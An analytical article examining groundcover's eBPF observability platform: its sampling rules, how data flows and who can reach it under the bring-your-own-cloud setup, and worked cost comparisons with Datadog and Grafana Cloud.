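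The sensor's metrics are unsampled. It counts requests and errors and measures response times before it discards anything, so an error-rate chart reflects every request it processed, even if most of those requests were discarded. By default, the platform also keeps calls to AI models in full. Customers can send it all their OpenTelemetry traces, although groundcover advises that for traces from other tools it is "often wise to configure some sampling mechanism". Roberts's phrase on the company blog, "no forced sampling", is much more accurate than the announcement's "zero sampling".

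The evidence on cardinality is less clear. According to the *Overview*, the platform's metrics ingester combines the metrics from all of a customer's sensors and "controls the final metric cardinality" before storage. The ingester might only merge duplicate series from different hosts, which would lose nothing important, or it might remove labels that an engineer would want. The company gives no numerical limit, so the claim of no cardinality limits could be true in practice.

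groundcover's *Controlling the eBPF sampling mechanism* describes three ways customers can force the platform to store every trace. A program can add a particular header to an HTTP request, or an engineer can label a pod or a namespace (a named group of resources in Kubernetes). A namespace label applies to all the namespace's pods, including those added later, but the engineer can still exempt a noisy pod. The platform checks only whether the header is present, so it stores a request even if the header's value is "false".

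A company could get close to zero sampling by labeling all its namespaces, except for anything its own filters exclude, but it would pay its cloud provider to store the data. A service with 1,000 requests a second handles 86.4 million a day, or 432 gigabytes before compression, assuming 5 kilobytes per request. groundcover presents forced sampling as an option for "more advanced use cases", which suggests that most customers keep the normal rules.

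Customers can also limit how many traces the sensor produces in each tenth of a second. The limit in the documentation's example is 10, which equals 100 traces a second. Traces that the platform marks as issues don't count towards the limit. If the limit applies to each sensor separately, a host with 1,000 normal requests a second could keep at most a tenth of them under the example setting.

The documentation gives no default sampling rate for normal requests. The only published figure is in groundcover's *True Kubernetes Observability with eBPF* (2023), Azulay's slides for a March conference. In the slides, the sensor captures the full contents and related logs when there is an error. When a request is slow, it captures other requests to the server and the server's processor use. For everything else, the slide reads "Sample 1%". The company may have changed the rate since then, and it doesn't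 appear to have explained publicly how these rules fit with "zero sampling".

Discarding data was part of the original design. Rabinovich told Software Engineering Radio that once he and Azulay started using eBPF they had "a bigger problem", because it produced even more data than instrumentation had. They solved it by processing the data on each node and saving a summary. This is sensible, and the three rules are better than keeping 1% of everything at random. But if AI agents need complete telemetry, as Azulay now argues, the default settings leave out much of what they need.

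### Deciding before or after the answer

*Trace Sampling 2.0* calls sampling head-based when the system decides at the start of a request whether to record it. Random sampling at a fixed rate usually works this way, and it adds little overhead because programs don't have to record the requests it rejects. Tail-based methods are more selective and wait until the end of a request to decide.

Tail-based sampling requires collecting all the data before deciding what to keep. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) explains that all the spans of a trace must travel to the same machine, which holds them in memory until the request is complete. In a large system, this takes a lot of memory and network capacity.

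groundcover's rules need the response time and the status code, so the sensor can only apply them after the response, as in tail-based sampling. It avoids most of the cost by deciding on the node, one exchange at a time. The drawback is that one node doesn't know what another has decided. In the slow checkout, charging the card took over two seconds and would count as unusual. Reading the basket took 18 milliseconds, as it presumably always does, so the sensor would treat it as a normal request and probably discard it. An engineer who wanted to know what was in the basket might not find it.

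*The Benefit of Hindsight* proposes a way around this. Each machine holds recent trace data for a while without sending it anywhere, and every request leaves "breadcrumbs" that identify the other machines it visited. When one machine detects a problem, it follows the breadcrumbs and signals the others to keep their parts of the trace. groundcover's documented rules include no such step.

### A fault that looks normal

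The three rules work well for faults that cause errors or delays. They are much weaker when the software gives a wrong answer at normal speed. Take a service that handles 1,000 requests a second and, in one case in 100,000, charges the customer the wrong amount. It reports success each time. In an hour it handles 3.6 million requests, of which

3,600,000 ÷ 100,000 = 36 are wrong.

To the sensor these look like any other normal request, so they can only survive as part of the baseline. If the platform keeps 1% of normal requests at random, each fault has a 99% chance of disappearing. The chance of keeping at least one of the 36 is

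1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30%.

A higher rate helps a lot:

| Normal requests kept | Stored per hour | Chance of keeping at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36,000 | 30% |
| 5% | 180,000 | 84% |
| 10% | 360,000 | 98% |
| 100% | 3,600,000 | 100% |

Over a whole day there would be 864 faults, and a 1% sample would almost certainly include a few of them. If the same faults returned an error code, the rule for errors could catch all 36 faults from the first hour, and the rate limit wouldn't affect them.

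These figures use the 1% sampling rate from Azulay's old slide, and the current default may be higher or lower. They also slightly overstate the benefit of complete storage, because a wrong charge can look normal, and an engineer with all 3.6 million requests still has to know what to search for. She usually finds out when a customer complains, and by then, as with order 88213, a 1% sample has probably dropped the one request she needs. Forced sampling on the payment service would have kept that request, but only if someone had turned it on before the customer paid.

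## Who can reach the data when it stays in the customer's cloud?

The data that the sensor keeps goes to storage in the customer's cloud account, which vendors call bring your own cloud (BYOC). The data plane, which processes and stores telemetry, runs in that account, while the control plane, which manages the data plane, runs in groundcover's.

The company overstates how isolated the data is. Telemetry leaves the customer's account when an engineer looks at it, although groundcover's AWS Marketplace listing promises that "telemetry never leaves your environment". groundcover also has enough access to build and run the system that stores the telemetry, although its product page, *Bring Your Own Cloud (BYOC) Observability*, says the company "never has direct access to your environment". The design still has a real advantage over a conventional service, because there is no central store of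 every customer's data for an attacker to steal.

### From the payment service to an engineer's screen

The sensor reads the payment service's log line about order 88213 on the node where the service runs, in the account that holds the shop's production systems. Other programs in the same cluster, the group of nodes that Kubernetes manages together, prepare the data. groundcover uses Vector, an open-source tool, to transform logs and traces, and the metrics ingester to process metrics.

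The line then goes to groundcover's backend, which normally runs on a separate cluster in a second account that the shop also owns. There, a program called the OpenTelemetry Collector converts the line and sends it to ClickHouse, the database for logs, traces and Kubernetes events. Metrics go to VictoriaMetrics, a database for measurements over time. According to groundcover's *Introduction*, the backend keeps logs for three days and metrics for seven by default. The customer can change both periods and move older data to object storage such as Amazon S3, which is cheaper but slower to search.

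Finally, an engineer opens groundcover's website and searches for the order. The search goes through groundcover's cloud to ClickHouse, and the log line comes back the same way.

| Step | What handles the log line | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and prepare | sensor, Vector | customer's production account |
| Receive and convert | OpenTelemetry Collector | customer's separate account |
| Store | ClickHouse | customer's separate account |
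| Archive | object storage | customer's separate account |
| Send to the browser | control plane | groundcover's |

### What passes through groundcover's cloud

groundcover's *Security considerations* says that by default "no data ever leaves your cluster", but its next paragraph describes an encrypted tunnel that moves data to the interface whenever someone opens it. Both statements can be true only if "leaves" refers to storage. groundcover does say it keeps none of the data that passes to the interface. A customer can't check this from outside, but it's believable, because storing copies would cost the company money and ruin its main selling point. Azulay was more careful in an interview with the technology site TFiR, saying "we don't own the data, we store it privately".

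groundcover's cloud does store account details, users' access rights and a few facts about each cluster, such as its name and number of nodes. Unless the customer opts out, groundcover also collects metrics and logs from its own programs in the customer's account. It says this information is anonymous and contains nothing about the customer's environment.

The telemetry that passes through is a small part of the total. Suppose a shop produces 432 gigabytes a day, like the busy service in the earlier sampling example, and 50 engineers each load 20 megabytes of search results. Then

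50 × 20 MB = 1 GB

passes through groundcover's cloud, or about 0.2% of the day's data. A conventional vendor would receive and store all 432 gigabytes. However, the 0.2% is probably more sensitive than average, because engineers often look up particular customers who have complained.

Whether groundcover could read this data in transit depends on where the encryption ends. With end-to-end encryption, only the browser and the backend have the keys, so groundcover's cloud forwards data it can't read. With ordinary web encryption, groundcover's cloud would decrypt each message and encrypt it again before forwarding it. groundcover says that the data is encrypted "all the way to the in-cluster data sources", which could describe either.

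The company's API, which lets customers' programs request data, suggests ordinary encryption. A program sends its request to api.groundcover.com with a header that identifies the customer's backend. TLS encrypts the header too, so groundcover's server has to decrypt the request to route it. The answer returns over the same connection, so the server can presumably read that as well. The website probably works similarly. Even if it used end-to-end encryption, groundcover would still supply the code that displays the data in the browser, and a malicious change to that code could copy whatever the engineer sees.

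The login creates a larger risk because users log in through groundcover's cloud, where an intruder might be able to impersonate an engineer and search everything in ClickHouse. That depends on how the backend verifies each search, which the company's architecture pages don't explain. groundcover's *Trust Center* lists a data flow diagram among its security documents, and customers could look there for the answer.

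Other vendors have avoided sending data through their own cloud. Pinecone, which sells a database for AI applications, also offers bring your own cloud (BYOC), but its customers' applications send requests directly to the database in the customer's cloud account. Pinecone still collects operational metrics and traces for support.

### Where the data may legally go

Some laws and contracts require companies to keep certain data in a particular country or region. BYOC makes this much easier, because the customer chooses where its cloud provider stores the telemetry. But European data protection law covers sending and viewing personal data as well as storing it. If an engineer in Frankfurt opened a log containing personal data that reached her through a server in the United States, this could raise a legal issue even if the server kept nothing.

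At least one customer, Nobl9, treats groundcover as a company that handles personal data. Nobl9 sells software for measuring the reliability of online services and switched to groundcover from Datadog. Its *Subprocessors* (2026) lists the outside companies that process personal data for it. The list includes groundcover, for logs containing names, usernames, email addresses and IP addresses, and gives the location as "EU or US". Nobl9 would have little reason to list groundcover if it were sure its logs never reached the company, but it may just be cautious, and the entry doesn't show that groundcover stores the logs.

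Customers should also check their contracts. Under groundcover's *Terms of Service* (2023), customers must keep health records and payment card data out of anything they send through the service, and groundcover may use that content to improve its products. These terms cover a service that groundcover hosts and predate BYOC's 2024 launch, so BYOC customers may well have different ones. A healthcare company such as b.well would need different terms because of the restriction on health records.

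### What the customer grants

To install the system on AWS, the customer usually creates a new account and gives groundcover a role in it, which is a set of permissions that the control plane can use. groundcover's *Setup BYOC with AWS* explains that the control plane first checks these permissions and then builds a private network, a Kubernetes cluster, storage and load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. The installation takes 20 to 30 minutes. The control plane keeps its access afterwards so that it can repair, resize and update the system.

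groundcover's *BYOC* page gives three isolation rules:

- Network routes prevent groundcover from sending traffic to the customer's production systems.
- Network routes also keep public traffic away from the BYOC deployment.
- The Kubernetes API, through which administrators control the cluster, is open to two internet addresses, both belonging to groundcover's control plane.

The rule about public traffic must have an exception, because the installation instructions mention a "public ingestion endpoint" to which sensors send data. Sending data requires a key, and groundcover issues separate keys for reading it, so a stolen sending key would mainly let someone add false telemetry.

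The rule about the Kubernetes API is hard to reconcile with the claim that groundcover never has direct access. The company doesn't specify the control plane's rights inside the cluster, but installing and updating databases requires permission to create and change pods. In Kubernetes, anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can usually give that pod access to the passwords stored in the namespace. The control plane could therefore probably obtain the database password and read the logs, even if groundcover never uses the control plane to do so.

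*BYOC*, a post on groundcover's blog (Dotis, 2026), describes the company's access as "scoped, auditable" and "walled off from telemetry data". Scoped, auditable access is plausible, because cloud providers can record what a role does. Walling that access off from telemetry data would require a technical barrier between the control plane and the databases it manages, and the three isolation rules don't include one.

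groundcover does restrict what its employees can do in the interface. Hicks (2026), in *BYOC Architecture Tradeoffs and Real World Lessons*, says that employees can't impersonate a customer's users by default and need an invitation from the customer. This is a useful protection against casual browsing, but it doesn't limit what the control plane can do with its role.

### Two published permission lists

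groundcover's setup guide doesn't list the role's permissions, although customers can inspect the role in their own AWS account. Two other BYOC vendors publish detailed lists, which give a fair idea of how much access this kind of service needs.

Redpanda sells software that carries streams of data between programs. A management program in the customer's account operates it. (Redpanda calls this program an agent, but it isn't an AI model.) Redpanda's *Agent IAM Policies in AWS* explains each permission and where it applies. The following are a few of them:

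| The program may | Where |
|---|---|
| do anything to a Kubernetes cluster | Redpanda's own cluster |
| do anything to a storage bucket | one management bucket |
| shut down machines permanently | machines with the Redpanda cluster's tag |
| add or remove tags | the whole account |
| delete groups of Kubernetes nodes | the whole account |

Redpanda uses tags, which are labels on cloud resources, to keep its program away from the customer's other machines. But the program can also add tags anywhere in the account, so an intruder who took control of it could put Redpanda's tag on an unrelated machine and then shut that machine down. The intruder could also delete another cluster's nodes without retagging them. Customers can add their own restrictions, but Redpanda warns that the installation will fail if they block something it needs.

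In a dedicated account, an intruder with these permissions would find only Redpanda's systems, which is a good reason to follow groundcover's advice and create a separate account for BYOC. Customers can also install the backend in an existing account alongside production systems, where groundcover relies on tags and network boundaries to keep the two separate. Customers who choose this option should check whether groundcover's role can add tags to resources it didn't create.

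ClickHouse, the company behind the database that groundcover uses, sells its own BYOC service. Its initial role on AWS can create storage, networks and further roles. The permission to create roles is especially powerful because a program with it may be able to create a role with more access than its own, unless the customer sets a limit. On Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, ClickHouse's permissions are limited to the project or subscription, the equivalents of an AWS account. groundcover creates much the same resources, so it probably needs similar permissions.

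Redpanda's management program fetches instructions from the control plane, and the company's employees connect only in emergencies, after stating a reason and getting approval. Redpanda doesn't say whether the customer has to approve. Customers can create the network and roles themselves, so that the program has only the permissions they give it.

### Which risks are smaller?

A conventional observability vendor stores its customers' telemetry centrally, so one successful attack could expose data from many of them. groundcover has no such central store. An intruder who could copy its databases but do nothing else would find account records, cluster names and logs from groundcover's own programs.

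Taking over the control plane would be much more serious. Azulay (2026) writes in *BYOC for Everyone* that groundcover manages "hundreds of isolated single-tenant deployments" in customers' accounts and updates them remotely. An intruder with the control plane's permissions might be able to enter any of them and copy, change or delete the data. Copying data from all of them would take longer than stealing one central database, and customers might notice unusual activity in their own cloud logs.

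Accidental failures are also less likely to spread because, as Hicks points out, a fault in one customer's deployment often stays there, whereas a fault in a shared service can affect everyone. An outage in groundcover's own cloud could still affect everyone. The backend can presumably keep collecting data, but engineers may be unable to log in and see it. Redpanda says its clusters stay available when they lose contact with the control plane, but its users don't need a vendor's website to read their data. As a backup, a groundcover customer could connect its own copy of Grafana, a popular program for displaying metrics, to VictoriaMetrics.

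BYOC also reduces the fees cloud providers charge for moving large amounts of data out of their networks, which affects the cost comparison with other vendors.

Dotis contrasts groundcover with Grafana Labs, which makes a more modest claim for its own BYOC service. Dotis quotes Grafana's chief technology officer, Tom Wilkie, as saying that the service "isn't designed to solve privacy concerns" and that buyers should think of it much like an ordinary online service. groundcover offers more privacy than a conventional service, but Wilkie's advice is still sensible for buyers deciding how far to trust the vendor's control plane.

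### Software updates

groundcover updates the backend automatically, so customers get security fixes quickly. It also means that a harmful update could reach many of them before anyone noticed. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, another maker of monitoring software, and used it to break into some of its customers' networks.

The sensor is a greater danger because it runs with administrator-level privileges on production machines. The network rule that keeps groundcover's backend away from production doesn't reduce this danger, since the sensor is already running there. But customers normally upgrade the sensor themselves by running a command, so they can test a new version on a few unimportant machines first.

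groundcover tells customers there is "nothing to worry about" because eBPF is safe by design. That is only partly true. The kernel's verifier makes crashes unlikely, but it can't tell whether the sensor is sending the data somewhere it shouldn't, and the part of the sensor outside the kernel doesn't go through it at all.

### The customer's own settings

A customer can also expose its data by mistake. The requests and responses that the sensor copies may contain passwords or home addresses. groundcover provides rules for hiding sensitive fields, but somebody has to know which fields are sensitive. Alerts can also send data outside the customer's cloud. One example in the documentation posts an alert's labels to the messaging service Slack, so a label containing a customer's name would end up on Slack's servers.

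Only groundcover's Enterprise plan lets administrators control which users can see or change particular data. The standard policies for administrators, editors and viewers all allow access to everything, so the customer has to write narrower ones. Combining two policies can give a user access that neither grants alone. Suppose an engineer has one policy that lets her edit in the test cluster and another that lets her view the production cluster. groundcover applies the higher permission to both clusters, so she can edit in production too.

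groundcover's API keys don't expire automatically. If a programmer accidentally published one, a stranger could use it to request telemetry through groundcover's public address until an administrator revoked it. A key has the same permissions as the account it belongs to, so restricting each program's permissions would limit the damage.

### Keeping more of the system in-house

groundcover offers two other setups for customers that want less contact with its cloud.

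| | BYOC | onPrem | airGapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts the data? | customer | customer | customer |
| Who hosts the interface? | groundcover | customer | customer |
| Who hosts the login? | groundcover | an outside cloud service | customer |
| Who maintains the backend? | groundcover | customer | customer |

With onPrem, the customer hosts the interface, so search results no longer need to pass through groundcover's cloud. According to APMdigest's *groundcover introduces onprem and airgapped offline observability solutions*, only the login takes place online. groundcover's architecture page is mostly consistent with this, but it also lists a program called the portal, which runs in onPrem installations and connects the customer's clusters to "groundcover's cloud backend". This may be left over from an earlier design. A buyer who chooses onPrem for privacy should ask what the portal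 sends.

An airGapped installation needs no connection to an outside cloud. The customer has to bring in updates itself and can't rely on groundcover to repair the system remotely. Even Agent Mode, groundcover's AI assistant, can work there if the customer supplies a model inside its own network.

groundcover says these two setups reduce the risk of outside exposure "all the way to zero". That is too strong for onPrem, which still depends on an outside login. It is nearly true of airGapped, although a harmful update could still damage the system and an employee could still copy the data.

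Both setups also require the customer's engineers to run and repair ClickHouse, VictoriaMetrics and the rest of the backend. The customer loses some features, including real user monitoring, which records how a website performs in visitors' browsers and is available only with BYOC. A bank or a defence contractor may accept these drawbacks. For most other companies, BYOC is probably the better choice, provided they use a separate account and read the role's permissions before granting them.

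## What does it cost compared with paying by volume?

Because telemetry stays in the customer's cloud account, the customer pays groundcover per host and also pays its cloud provider for the backend's machines and storage. The cloud bill grows with the amount of data. A conventional vendor's price covers both the software and the infrastructure. At list prices, groundcover is much cheaper for a company that produces a lot of data per host, but it can cost more for one that produces little.

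### List prices

groundcover's *Predictable price based on hosts, not data* listed three paid plans in late October 2026. AWS's *Groundcover. The observability platform for engineers and agents* listed the same plans a month later, two of them at higher prices.

| Plan | groundcover's website | AWS Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $30 | $35 |
| Enterprise | $35 | $40 |
| On Premise | $50 | $50 |

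These prices are per host per month, and the AWS prices are for one-month contracts. groundcover also has a free plan, which keeps data for 12 hours. Another groundcover listing on AWS shows a "Team" plan at $20, which is probably an old price. If so, the price of the cheapest paid plan on the marketplace has risen 75%.

groundcover charges for the average number of hosts over the month, whatever their size. Datadog counts the hosts that use its tracing product every hour and normally charges for the ninth-highest count of the month. Suppose a shop runs 80 hosts but doubles them to 160 for three busy hours every evening. Its average is

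(21 × 80 + 3 × 160) ÷ 24 = 90 hosts.

groundcover would charge for 90 hosts and Datadog for 160. A spike that lasted only eight hours in the whole month wouldn't affect Datadog's count at all.

Datadog publishes its own list prices, as do Grafana Labs in Grafana Labs' *Send more, charge more is broken. We are changing it*. The main monthly charges are:

| Charge | Datadog, billed annually | Grafana Cloud Pro |
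|---|---|---|
| Monitoring machines | $15 or $23 per host | $7.20 per host and $0.50 per container |
| Tracing applications | $31 per host | $18 per host |
| Receiving logs | $0.10 per GB | $0.45 per GB |
| Making logs searchable | $1.70 per million, for 15 days | no separate charge |
| Keeping logs | no separate charge | $0.10 per GB |

Grafana Labs charges the same rates per gigabyte for traces as for logs, and $6.50 for every 1,000 metric series. Datadog's tracing fee covers 150 gigabytes of spans and a million indexed spans per host. Beyond that, spans cost the same as logs. Datadog charges 50% more for logs that exceed the volume a customer committed to.

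### Two formulas

In simplified form, the two kinds of pricing work like this:

```
BYOC cost    = licence per host × average hosts + cloud bill
Volume cost  = fee per host × hosts + price per TB × TB of data
```

groundcover claims in its documentation that the cost of observability is "completely separated" from the volume of data. This is true of the licence but not of the cloud bill, which covers storing and searching the data. *SaaS vs Self-Hosted Observability* (2026), the company's buyer's guide, correctly explains that more logs and traces increase the customer's storage but not the licence fee. The company's cost calculator, *Compare your true observability cost*, also includes infrastructure in its estimates.

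groundcover doesn't publish typical cloud bills, but ClickHouse's *BYOC cost model (AWS)* ranks the charges for a similar service. Rented machines come first, followed by object storage, disks and network traffic. The fixed fee for a Kubernetes cluster and the cost of load balancers are smaller.

### Estimating the cloud bill

ClickHouse's *Estimating resources* gives a starting point for sizing a telemetry system built on its database, which groundcover uses. A system that receives 25.9 TB a month needs about four virtual processors, one for receiving data and three for searching it. The estimate assumes the database compresses data to a tenth of its original size, which ClickHouse considers cautious for logs and traces.

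Suppose a processor costs $30 a month, the price implied by one of the examples in groundcover's guide, and disk storage costs $0.10 per gigabyte. The customer keeps everything for 30 days. Each terabyte received then costs

4 × $30 ÷ 25.9 = $4.63 for processors and

100 GB × $0.10 = $10 for storage,

or about $15 in total. Datadog's *Cluster Sizing*, a guide to Datadog's own BYOC product for logs, leads to a similar result. It recommends 6.5 processors and 5 TB of object storage for a terabyte a day, which comes to about $10 per terabyte at the same processor price and $0.023 per gigabyte of storage.

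A real system needs spare capacity and often a second copy of the data, and the company also pays for traffic between data centres. The example below therefore uses $50 per terabyte, more than three times the basic estimate. It also adds a fixed $1,000 a month for metrics, the Kubernetes cluster and other parts of the backend that a company needs even if it has few logs.

At 3 TB a month, this comes to $1,150. groundcover's guide quotes outside estimates of the monthly cost of open-source systems. Storing 100 GB of logs a day, which is also 3 TB a month, costs about $500, and metrics from 100 nodes cost $801. These total $1,301, so the assumptions seem roughly right, if slightly low at small volumes.

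The cost also depends on how long the customer keeps its data. According to groundcover's *Custom data retention*, BYOC customers keep logs and metrics for 30 days and traces for 7 by default. The company's *Introduction* gives much shorter periods for logs and metrics. Keeping everything for 90 days would triple the $10 for storage, unless the customer moved older data to object storage. According to groundcover's *Storage Management*, administrators can set up this move themselves for logs and traces.

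Searching also costs money. A company with 30 TB of data a month that made ten searches a second, instead of the one that ClickHouse assumes, would need 12 to 35 processors for them, costing about $350 to $1,050 a month. The range is wide because ClickHouse's table allows three times as many processors for searches as its written rule does. Few engineering teams search that often, but AI agents might. Agent Mode adds a further cost because it uses Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, in the customer's AWS account. Datadog charges for its AI features in credits, and an automatic investigation uses about 2.5 credits, or $2.50 at the annual price.

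### A company with 100 hosts

Take a company with 100 hosts and 1,000 containers. A groundcover Enterprise licence costs

100 × $35 × 12 = $42,000 a year,

or $3,500 a month. The company wants to monitor its machines and trace its applications, so its host fees would be $46 per host with Datadog, or $4,600 a month. With Grafana Cloud they would be $25.20 per host, plus $500 for the containers, or $3,020.

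This example assumes that all the data consists of logs averaging one kilobyte each, so a terabyte contains a billion of them. Datadog would charge $100 to receive a terabyte and $1,700 to index all of it. If the customer indexed only 5%, as in Datadog's example of excluding routine web logs, indexing would cost $85. Grafana Labs would charge $550 per terabyte, including storage.

The monthly totals for a quiet company and a busy one are:

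| | 1 TB a month | 30 TB a month |
|---|---|---|
| groundcover licence | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Cloud bill | $1,050 | $2,500 |
| **groundcover total** | **$4,550** | **$6,000** |
| Grafana Cloud | $3,570 | $19,520 |
| Datadog, 5% of logs indexed | $4,785 | $10,150 |
| Datadog, all logs indexed | $6,400 | $58,600 |

With 30 times as much data, groundcover's total cost rises by about a third, and the cloud bill's share of it grows from 23% to 42%. The cost still depends on volume, but far less than the other vendors' prices do.

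If V is the number of terabytes a month, groundcover and Grafana Cloud cost the same when

4,500 + 50V = 3,020 + 550V,

so V = 1,480 ÷ 500, or about 3 TB a month. That is roughly one gigabyte per host per day. Below that volume Grafana Cloud is cheaper, and above it groundcover is.

Datadog costs more than groundcover at any volume in this example because its host fees alone are $100 more than groundcover's licence and fixed cloud costs. If the company didn't need tracing, Datadog's host fees would drop to $1,500, and the two would cost the same at 1.7 TB a month with every log indexed, or at 22 TB with 5% indexed.

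The size of each log makes a big difference to Datadog's price. Datadog gives a typical range of 500 bytes to 3 kilobytes, so indexing a whole terabyte could cost anywhere from about $570 to $3,400. Datadog also sells a cheaper kind of storage, called Flex, for logs that engineers rarely search. Keeping all 30 TB there for a month would bring the total to

$4,600 + $3,000 + $1,500 = $9,100,

plus a fee for searching that Datadog doesn't publish. Flex logs can't trigger alarms. For a company that can accept that, $9,100 is a more realistic comparison than $58,600.

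The table leaves out the cost of sending data to a conventional vendor. AWS charges about $0.09 per gigabyte for data sent to the internet, which would add $2,700 a month at 30 TB. Compressing the data first removes most of that cost, and private connections may be cheaper.

### Fewer, larger machines

A company can lower its groundcover licence fee by running the same programs on fewer, larger machines. If it replaced its 100 hosts with 25 that were four times as big, the fee would fall from $42,000 a year to $10,500. The cloud bill for the backend would stay about the same because the programs would produce as much data as before.

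Grafana Cloud and Datadog also charge by the host for some features, so their prices would fall too, but data makes up more of the bill. At 30 TB a month, groundcover's total would drop by 44%, to $3,375, while Grafana Cloud's would drop by only 10%. Splitting the same work across 400 small machines has the opposite effect:

| Hosts | groundcover licence per month | Same cost as Grafana Cloud at |
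|---|---|---|
| 25 | $875 | 1.5 TB a month |
| 100 | $3,500 | 3.0 TB a month |
| 400 | $14,000 | 8.8 TB a month |

groundcover's guide acknowledges this weakness and warns that a company with many quiet nodes still pays for each one.

Using fewer, larger machines doesn't lower the bill with every vendor. Dynatrace's *Pricing you can trust* lists full monitoring at $0.01 an hour for each gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) of memory, so one large machine costs the same as four a quarter of its size. Datadog's most expensive tracing plan includes code profiling for only four containers per host and charges $2 for each extra one, which reduces the saving from packing more containers onto a machine.

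There is good reason not to consolidate onto too few hosts, because when one of 25 fails, the company loses 4% of its capacity, compared with 1% if it had 100. Still, a company already considering larger machines would have another reason to switch.

### Discounts and staff time

Large customers rarely pay list prices. Datadog offers discounts to customers with at least 500 hosts or three billion log events a month, and Grafana Labs sells metrics for as little as $3 per 1,000 series, less than half the list price, to customers that commit to spending enough. groundcover also negotiates. At 30 TB a month, Datadog would need to discount its price by about 41% to match groundcover if the customer indexed 5% of its logs, and by about 90% if it indexed them all. A 41% discount seems possible for a big customer, but 90% doesn't.

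BYOC customers can also get discounts on their cloud bill. Grafana Labs says users of its own BYOC service benefit from any terms they have negotiated with their cloud provider, and the same should be true for groundcover's customers. Grafana's service requires a commitment of at least three years.

Staff time could matter more than any of this. groundcover estimates in its guide that even a conventional service takes about a quarter of one engineer's time, mostly for looking after collectors and dashboards. groundcover runs the backend for BYOC customers, so they avoid much of the work of a fully self-hosted system, but they still have to manage an extra cloud account, watch its costs and review the access they have granted.

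The guide puts the full first-year cost of a senior engineer at $290,000 or more. If BYOC took up an extra 10% of that engineer's time, it would add about $2,400 a month and raise the break-even point with Grafana Cloud from 3 TB to nearly 8 TB. The 10% is only an illustration, because there is no published measurement of how much time BYOC customers spend on it.

Switching vendors also takes engineering time. One estimate quoted in the guide is that moving 100 hosts from Datadog to a self-hosted system costs $60,000 to $80,000. Moving to groundcover is probably easier, but if it cost the same, the company with 30 TB a month would recover the money in about five months when switching from Grafana Cloud and in 14 to 19 months when switching from Datadog with 5% of its logs indexed.

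### TRM Labs and b.well

The two customers that groundcover named in its funding announcement both report large savings. TRM Labs, the company that traces cryptocurrency payments, says it cut its observability costs by more than 80% while collecting more than twice as much data. Relative to the amount of data, it now pays less than

0.2 ÷ 2 = 10% of what it paid before,

a reduction of over 90%.

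Shaffer (2026), an engineer at TRM, describes the change in *eBPF at Scale*. TRM's previous vendor, which he doesn't name, charged for every event it received and every search. To stay within budget, TRM kept only a few dozen of the hundreds of metrics that Kubernetes produced. TRM has since removed those restrictions.

Shaffer gives no dollar amounts and doesn't say whether the 80% saving includes the new cloud bill. If it doesn't, and TRM's cloud bill is 71% of its licence fee, as in the 30 TB example, TRM would now pay $20 to groundcover and about $14 to its cloud provider for every $100 it once spent. It would still have saved 66%, or 83% per unit of data. The cloud bill could therefore reduce the saving substantially, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

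The move required a lot of work. TRM runs some of its products on Render, a hosting service that doesn't allow access to the kernel, so it had to build a separate pipeline for their logs. During the move it sent the same data to both vendors, and it rebuilt more than 100 dashboards with help from Claude. Infrastructure engineers also held training sessions for the other teams. Shaffer doesn't count any of this in the savings. The data from Render may not add to TRM's licence fee, though, because groundcover charges only for hosts that its sensor monitors.

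groundcover's copy of Shaffer's post carries three extra figures above his text, including a 72% decrease in the hours spent on maintenance. None of them appears in the version on TRM's website, and groundcover doesn't explain how anyone measured them.

b.well, the healthcare software company, reports more specific numbers. In groundcover's *b.well Debugs AI-Scale Healthcare Workloads Without Sampling or Surprise Bills*, its monthly spending falls from between $15,000 and $30,000 to less than $10,000, while it collects about ten times as much application data. That makes each unit of data at least 93% cheaper.

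Much of the extra data comes from keeping what b.well used to discard. It had stored 25% of its production traces and 5% of its other traces in Datadog, so keeping them all would mean 4 times as many production traces and 20 times as many of the others. Seeing every trace helped engineers find a fault that added 30 seconds to some requests, and one of them doubted that they would have found it otherwise. But if b.well had stayed with Datadog, it could have continued sampling, so its bill might not have grown tenfold.

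The case study also contradicts Azulay's claim in his funding post that b.well had "dropped logs entirely" because of the cost. The company had kept its logs out of Datadog and stored them in a separate Grafana system. groundcover doesn't specify whether the old bill included that system or whether the new one includes AWS charges. If the new figure covers only the licence, an AWS bill of more than $5,000 could cancel the saving compared with the lowest old bill. On the earlier assumptions, b.well would need to collect about 80 TB a month for its AWS bill to reach $5,000.

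Both customers probably saved money. But groundcover chose which stories to publish, and any customers whose bills rose would have little reason to appear on its website.

### Outside comparisons

There doesn't seem to be an independent study that compares groundcover's full cost with its competitors'. groundcover's guide does quote a model from the website jslet.com that prices several alternatives for companies of three sizes. The model uses made-up companies and doesn't include groundcover, but its list prices are easy to add. All figures are per month:

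| Hosts | groundcover Enterprise, licence only | Grafana Cloud | New Relic | Datadog | Self-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1,050 | $850 | $750 | $4,200 | $1,450 |
| 200 | $7,000 | $8,300 | $7,200 | $36,270 | $4,900 |
| 1,200 | $42,000 | $48,000 | not given | $201,000 | $22,500 |

The self-built system uses open-source software, and its price includes an engineer's time. With 200 hosts, groundcover would be more expensive than New Relic if the cloud bill exceeded $200, and more expensive than Grafana Cloud if it exceeded $1,300. At all three sizes, groundcover would be far cheaper than Datadog.

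The guide doesn't give the data volumes behind the model, so a company with unusually large amounts of data per host could do much better with groundcover than the table suggests. Even so, most of the savings that groundcover advertises seem to depend on the customer leaving Datadog or a similarly expensive vendor.

### What each price encourages

Azulay argues that volume pricing sets vendors against their customers, because vendors earn more when customers send more data, and customers respond by sending less. The argument has some merit, and bills can also rise by accident. groundcover's guide describes a startup that left detailed debugging logs switched on for six months. Its Datadog bill reached $6,780 in one month, more than three times the $2,100 it paid AWS to run its product.

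But a price on data also gives engineers a reason to remove data that nobody uses. Riot Games, another example in the guide, was collecting up to 3.8 petabytes (3,800 TB) of logs a month and found that 40% to 60% of them weren't used in any alarm or dashboard. It then cut 2 petabytes. With groundcover, those 2 petabytes wouldn't have affected the licence fee, but at $50 per terabyte they would still have added $100,000 a month to the cloud bill.

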